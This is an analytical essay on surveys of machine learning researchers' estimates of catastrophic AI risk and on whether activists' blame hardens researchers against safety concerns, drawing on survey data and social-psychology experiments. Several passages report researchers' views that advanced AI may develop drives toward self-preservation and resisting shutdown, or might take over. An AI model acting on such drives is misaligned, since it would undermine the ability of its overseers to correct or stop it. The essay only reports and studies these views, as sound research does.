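In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. They asked respondents to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents then gave probabilities for five long-run effects on humanity, the worst being "Extremely Bad (e.g., human extinction)".

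AI Impacts repeated its 2016 survey in 2022 and 2023 with almost identical questions, and in 2023 it contacted authors from six publication venues instead of two. The results come from the 2016 survey and from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
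| Median chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean chance of an extremely bad outcome | – | 14% | 9% |
| Share giving it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share wanting safety research to have higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

Respondents' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was the same in 2016 and 2022, but Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, reported that the share who put the chance at 50% or more rose from 3% to 9%. The share who wanted society to give safety research "much more" priority rose from 14% to 33% over the same period, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). Still, a quarter of the 2022 respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero.

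The best evidence for hardening in these surveys is that the share of researchers who saw at least a 10% chance of disaster fell by ten percentage points between 2022 and 2023. Between the two rounds, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and advocates published the one-sentence statement on extinction and an open letter calling for a pause. The standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

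But respondents also became slightly less confident of an extremely *good* outcome, so their estimates moved towards the middle from both ends. Becoming resistant to talk of extinction would not obviously make someone less hopeful about AI.

Part of the fall may also come from people who quit the survey partway. In 2022 only 559 of the 738 respondents answered the question about outcomes, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. If the 179 who didn't answer in 2022 were half as likely as the others to see a 10% chance of disaster, the 2022 figure for all respondents would be about 42% instead of 48%, and more than half of the fall would disappear. If none of them saw such a chance, the figure would be 36%, and there would be no fall. Because their views are unknown, the comparison between the two years is weak evidence of a change.

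Respondents also rated how far other people's concerns about AI come from misunderstanding AI research. In 2022, 59% of researchers answered "almost entirely" or "to a large extent", compared with 55% in 2023. This was the survey's closest measure of what researchers thought of the people warning them, and it gives no sign that a year of loud warnings had made researchers more contemptuous.

Respondents who agreed that there is a risk did not necessarily want AI to slow down. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 39% said faster progress would. Many researchers who want faster progress evidently don't dismiss the danger, though an advocate might assume they do.

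The surveys also ended before most of the events that could test for hardening. By October 2023, researchers had heard many warnings, but few had heard anyone call them evil, and nobody had gone on hunger strike outside their offices. Grace wrote in AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on its methods that a fourth round had taken place in 2024 and that its results were "coming soon".

### Researchers who declined the survey

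Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected objections to the 2023 AI Impacts survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to answer them. He thought many came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and objected to having to assume that machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey asked about extinction without saying how it would happen. Others noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, or that it hadn't contacted people who publish at AI ethics conferences.

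Grace answered that at least one survey should find out whether most AI researchers take the risk seriously. AI Impacts also defends its methods, noting that it described the subject in its invitations only as "the future of AI progress" and offered $50 for taking part. About 95% of those who answered any question in the 2023 survey reached the end. Researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of superhuman machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the same as everyone else. This is a convincing reply to the charge that worried volunteers produced the headline figure.

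The wording of the questions is a more serious problem. In 2022, one group of respondents gave a median probability of 5% that AI advances would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Another group gave a median of 10% that the same disaster would happen because humans couldn't control AI. That is only one way it could happen, so it can't be more likely than the disaster overall. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but answers that vary this much with wording can't reveal small changes in belief.

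Who ignored the email matters more for the question about blame. Dietterich's refusal shows how a survey could miss hardening attitudes. Researchers who are tired of hearing about extinction may recognise AI Impacts from earlier rounds and decline, so those who do answer will seem as open-minded as ever. The response rate did fall from round to round, but this is weak evidence because surveys sent to more people usually get lower rates. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why. Only 12 of the tens of thousands contacted used it, and two of them declined partly to prevent consequences they expected from such surveys, such as campaigns to slow AI down.

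The survey also under-represents the people whom advocates accuse most often. When Grace and colleagues compared samples of respondents and non-respondents from 2023, people working in industry were only 61% as common among the respondents. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. Prominence made little difference to the answers, however. Of the respondents with more than 10,000 citations, 56% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Famous sceptics such as Ng and LeCun are therefore a poor guide to what other famous researchers think.

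Advocates have also used the survey to accuse researchers. Under Grace's article on the 2022 results, one commenter was appalled that researchers saw such risks and carried on, and wrote, "They are the baddies, and they increasingly know it". Another thought this accusation was counterproductive, because most machine learning researchers work on things that don't lead to dangerous AI. They compared it to an anti-nuclear protester yelling at an engineer who runs wind tunnel simulations to design cars. The first commenter replied that researchers might well find stigma unfair, but asked, "So what?"

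A researcher who honestly answered 10% and then read this exchange might answer 2% next time without having changed their mind. There is no evidence that anyone did this, and probably few respondents read the forum. But if accusers treat candid answers as admissions of guilt, later surveys will be harder to interpret.

### How a minority could harden unnoticed

Even a clear rise in average concern would not rule out the possibility that blame had hardened some researchers. Suppose, in a hypothetical group, that 100 researchers all put the risk at 10%. Over the next year, 90 of them see impressive new models and raise their estimates to 12%. Activists denounce the other ten, who react by cutting theirs to 2%. The average rises from 10% to 11% and the median from 10% to 12%, although blame has made a tenth of the group less concerned.

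Detecting the hardened minority would have required asking respondents whether they had been denounced, or following the same people over time. The published rounds sampled people who had recent papers at the chosen venues. Many students and newcomers joined the field between 2016 and 2023, so the rise in support for safety research may be due as much to them as to people changing their minds. In 2022 AI Impacts also contacted everyone who had completed its 2016 survey or a similar one from 2019, to compare the same people's answers over time. A panel like this could separate changes of mind from selection effects, but explaining why people changed their minds would still require a question about blame.

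Newer surveys of experts don't fill the gap. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts, but 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company. People who study AI risk for a living are among the least likely to have become more resistant to the idea that AI is risky.

### Tools or agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a smaller survey on why researchers disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people contacted had published at NeurIPS. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, some of Field's LinkedIn connections and safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge that Field attended. Two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked on safety.

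Their answers tended to reflect one of two outlooks. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool thought that future systems wouldn't have goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The first group also wanted AGI sooner.

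Many respondents knew little about the arguments they were judging. Some 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the phrase, which refers to Stuart Russell's argument against LeCun that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on. Respondents who knew the concept well were less likely to think that future AIs will be tools without goals (29% compared with 41%). Only 15% of those who knew about "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise systems more capable than people) thought we can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others.

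Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. If so, blame has little bearing on the views of many sceptics, who have barely encountered the arguments and have not been condemned for ignoring them. But the evidence is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was 0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. About ten respondents were safety researchers, who know the terms and worry about the danger as part of their job, and they alone could account for some of the correlation. People may also learn the terms because they are already worried.

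Larger surveys have found a similar but modest pattern. In 2023, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it. One table in the article by Grace and colleagues implies a much larger gap, with 71% of the first group giving an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But another table lists a median of 5% for that outcome in what seems to be the same group. The two tables can't both be right, so the smaller difference is safer to use.

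The two outlooks also overlap more than their names suggest. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, while 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. Such a person might seem completely dismissive when telling an activist that the fears are exaggerated, but would express concern if asked a different question.

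### Do arguments change researchers' minds?

Field also ran a small experiment. Respondents rated nine statements about AI, read one of four passages chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. One passage was Russell's summary of the alignment problem, and another was an old essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy warning about several technologies. The third was a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. The fourth, a magazine article on preventing the misuse of AI, served as a comparison because it didn't mention AGI or extinction.

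Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading the passages, but not by enough to rule out chance. They found Russell's the most convincing. Field suspects that people may be defensive about their beliefs and find it hard to revise them.

The experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage. Comparing only the final answers of two groups that size would usually miss a difference of less than about one point on the five-point scale, and short passages rarely change experts' answers that much on any topic.

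None of the passages accused the reader, but some respondents were still annoyed. One wrote, "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events." Another thought the passage extrapolated naively from a few data points and compared this to assuming that transistors will keep shrinking forever. Had a protester been present, someone might have mistakenly attributed the respondents' irritation to being blamed.

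Field took the nine statements from interviews by Vael Gates, who spoke to around 100 AI experts in March 2022. Gates presented the standard arguments for extinction risk and asked them what they thought. Field transcribed 42 of these interviews, used Anthropic's model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments, and reworded the nine most common as statements that people could rate. The statements include the claims that AGI is too far away to worry about, that we can just turn the machines off, and that safety work wastes time.

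None of the nine objections is a complaint about being blamed. This fits the view that researchers had technical or practical reasons for doubt before accusations became common. But the method could easily have missed such complaints, because "You're making me feel guilty" isn't an objection to an argument, and a search for objections would probably pass over it. An analyst would have to read the transcripts specifically for guilt to know whether it came up unprompted.

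According to Field, Gates also found that machine learning researchers prefer material written by people in their own field, with more technical detail and less philosophy. An advocate who fails to persuade them may therefore have used the wrong kind of argument, and could mistake their disagreement for hostility.

### What safety researchers regret

Some people in AI safety agree that their movement has argued badly. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 of them on behalf of FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, between March 2023 and February 2024, and asked what big mistakes the movement had made. Nine thought it relied too much on abstract theory, a fault that Field's irritated respondents also found in their reading. Eight thought it was too insular. Some of those eight wanted closer ties with universities or with people who study AI's present harms, and others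 complained about off-putting jargon such as "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe.

Six interviewees thought the movement communicated poorly with outsiders. Four said that some of its members put people off with extreme or weird views, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's confidence that things will go wrong, or that PauseAI might put people off if it leaned further into protest. Ben Cottier wanted advocates to show empathy for the other side even when critics became more hostile, because polarisation leads to less action. David Krueger, by contrast, thought advocates were too afraid of sensational phrases such as "AI might take over", which get attention and make the worry clear.

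Richard Ngo blamed the movement's behaviour more than its language. He thought it was too eager to gain money, influence and control over how AI turns out, and that this had made many outsiders deeply mistrust it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether someone wants power for the reasons they give. If Ngo is right, researchers could still distrust advocates who stopped insulting them.

McLean does not report blaming individual researchers as one of the main mistakes. Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind existed, and three thought the movement was too cosy with them. Adam Gleave, another safety researcher, wanted people to be less afraid of criticising companies that neglect safety. These views suggest that some insiders at the time worried more about too little confrontation with the companies than too much.

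McLean warns that the 17 participants aren't a representative sample. All of them took extinction risk at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from Yudkowsky's organisation took part. They were also describing how other people react to the movement, so any participant who fears that protests put researchers off may be right but is making a prediction, much like Ngo and Miller in 2023.

### Resenting people who refuse

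Psychologists have tested reactions to moral criticism more directly, though not on AI researchers. *The Rejection of Moral Rebels* (Monin, Sawyer and Marquez, 2008) reports four studies of how people see someone who refuses to join in a wrong. In one, participants had to decide which of several suspects had committed a burglary, and the evidence pointed to the only black man. They then learned that another person had refused to do the task because it was racist. People who had done the task disliked the refuser, but people who had only observed it did not.

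The refuser hadn't criticised the participants. In a further study, participants' dislike depended on their expecting the refuser to look down on them. The dislike disappeared in the last study, in which participants first described a trait or value important to them. The researchers concluded that people resent a rebel whose example threatens their good opinion of themselves.

An AI researcher who turns down a job at a frontier company, or resigns from one, is in much the same position as the refuser. These studies predict that colleagues who stay will resent the decision even if the researcher blames no one, while the public may admire it. Coxon's case fits only the prediction about the public, since several colleagues who stayed publicly praised what he wrote. Unlike the participants in the experiment, who learned only afterwards that someone had objected to their task, many of these colleagues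 already shared his fears.

In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2012) found a similar reaction to vegetarians. Of the meat-eaters asked for words they associated with vegetarians, 47% offered negative ones. The words were more negative among people who expected vegetarians to feel morally superior. This is only a correlation, and people who already dislike vegetarians may be more likely to expect them to feel superior.

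Their second study dealt with that problem by varying the order of the questions. Some participants predicted how vegetarians would judge meat-eaters before rating vegetarians, while others rated them first. Those who predicted first gave vegetarians lower ratings. No vegetarian had said anything to them, so expecting criticism was enough to lower the ratings. A researcher who has heard harsher criticism elsewhere may still resent an advocate who speaks gently.

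Hornsey, Oppes and Svensson (2002) found in *"It's OK if we say it, but you can't"* that people were less defensive about criticism of their group when it came from a member than when it came from an outsider. This suggests that AI researchers would be less defensive if Bengio or Coxon accused them of recklessness than if an outside activist did. But people who resign may stop counting as insiders, particularly once they join a campaign against their former employer.

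These three papers are about how people feel towards a critic or a refuser, which is a different outcome from hardening. Someone who dislikes vegetarians may or may not have changed their mind about how much animals suffer. Boaz Barak was similarly angry about being compared to Eichmann, but continued to take the risk from AI seriously. The experiments support Ngo's prediction that blame makes researchers less willing to talk, but not the further claim that it makes them doubt the danger.

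### Changing the facts to fit the act

*Don't Mind Meat?* by Bastian and colleagues (2012) comes closer, because it measured what people believed about the world. The paper starts from the premise that many people enjoy meat but don't like harming creatures with minds. One way to resolve this conflict is to believe that the animals have less of a mind.

In the first of three studies, participants attributed fewer mental abilities to animals they considered suitable for eating. This could be because people choose to eat less intelligent animals, so the second study varied what meat-eaters knew about an animal's fate. They attributed fewer mental abilities to an animal when reminded that it would suffer and die for meat. In the third study, participants who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards denied animals' minds more than others did, and this denial reduced their discomfort.

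The experiments show that people can adjust a factual belief to protect something they want to do, even within a single session. An AI researcher who likes the work and doesn't want to endanger anyone could similarly remove the conflict by deciding that the danger is small. Bengio admitted in his letter to doing much the same.

But nobody in these studies blamed the participants. A reminder of the harm or the prospect of a meal was enough to change their answers. The results are better evidence for motivated reasoning in general than for hardening in response to blame. If the same thing happens to AI researchers, either a polite talk about extinction risk or a new job offer could make some of them more dismissive.

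There are also reasons to doubt that the effect would be as strong among researchers. A diner who feels uneasy about eating a cow has few other excuses, whereas a researcher can justify the work without changing their estimate of the risk, for example by arguing that someone else would do it anyway. Researchers also have colleagues who will challenge a bad technical argument. But a career is much harder to give up than a meal, so researchers may have a stronger motive to believe that their work does no harm.

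To separate the effect of blame from that of a reminder, an experiment would need to give two groups of researchers the same account of how AI could cause extinction, and tell only one group that people who do their job are responsible. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment on AI researchers, though Field's survey already contains most of the design. Each group would need about 400 people for the experiment to detect a small effect reliably. At Field's response rate of 10%, that means writing to roughly 8,000 researchers, fewer than half as many as AI Impacts contacted in 2023.
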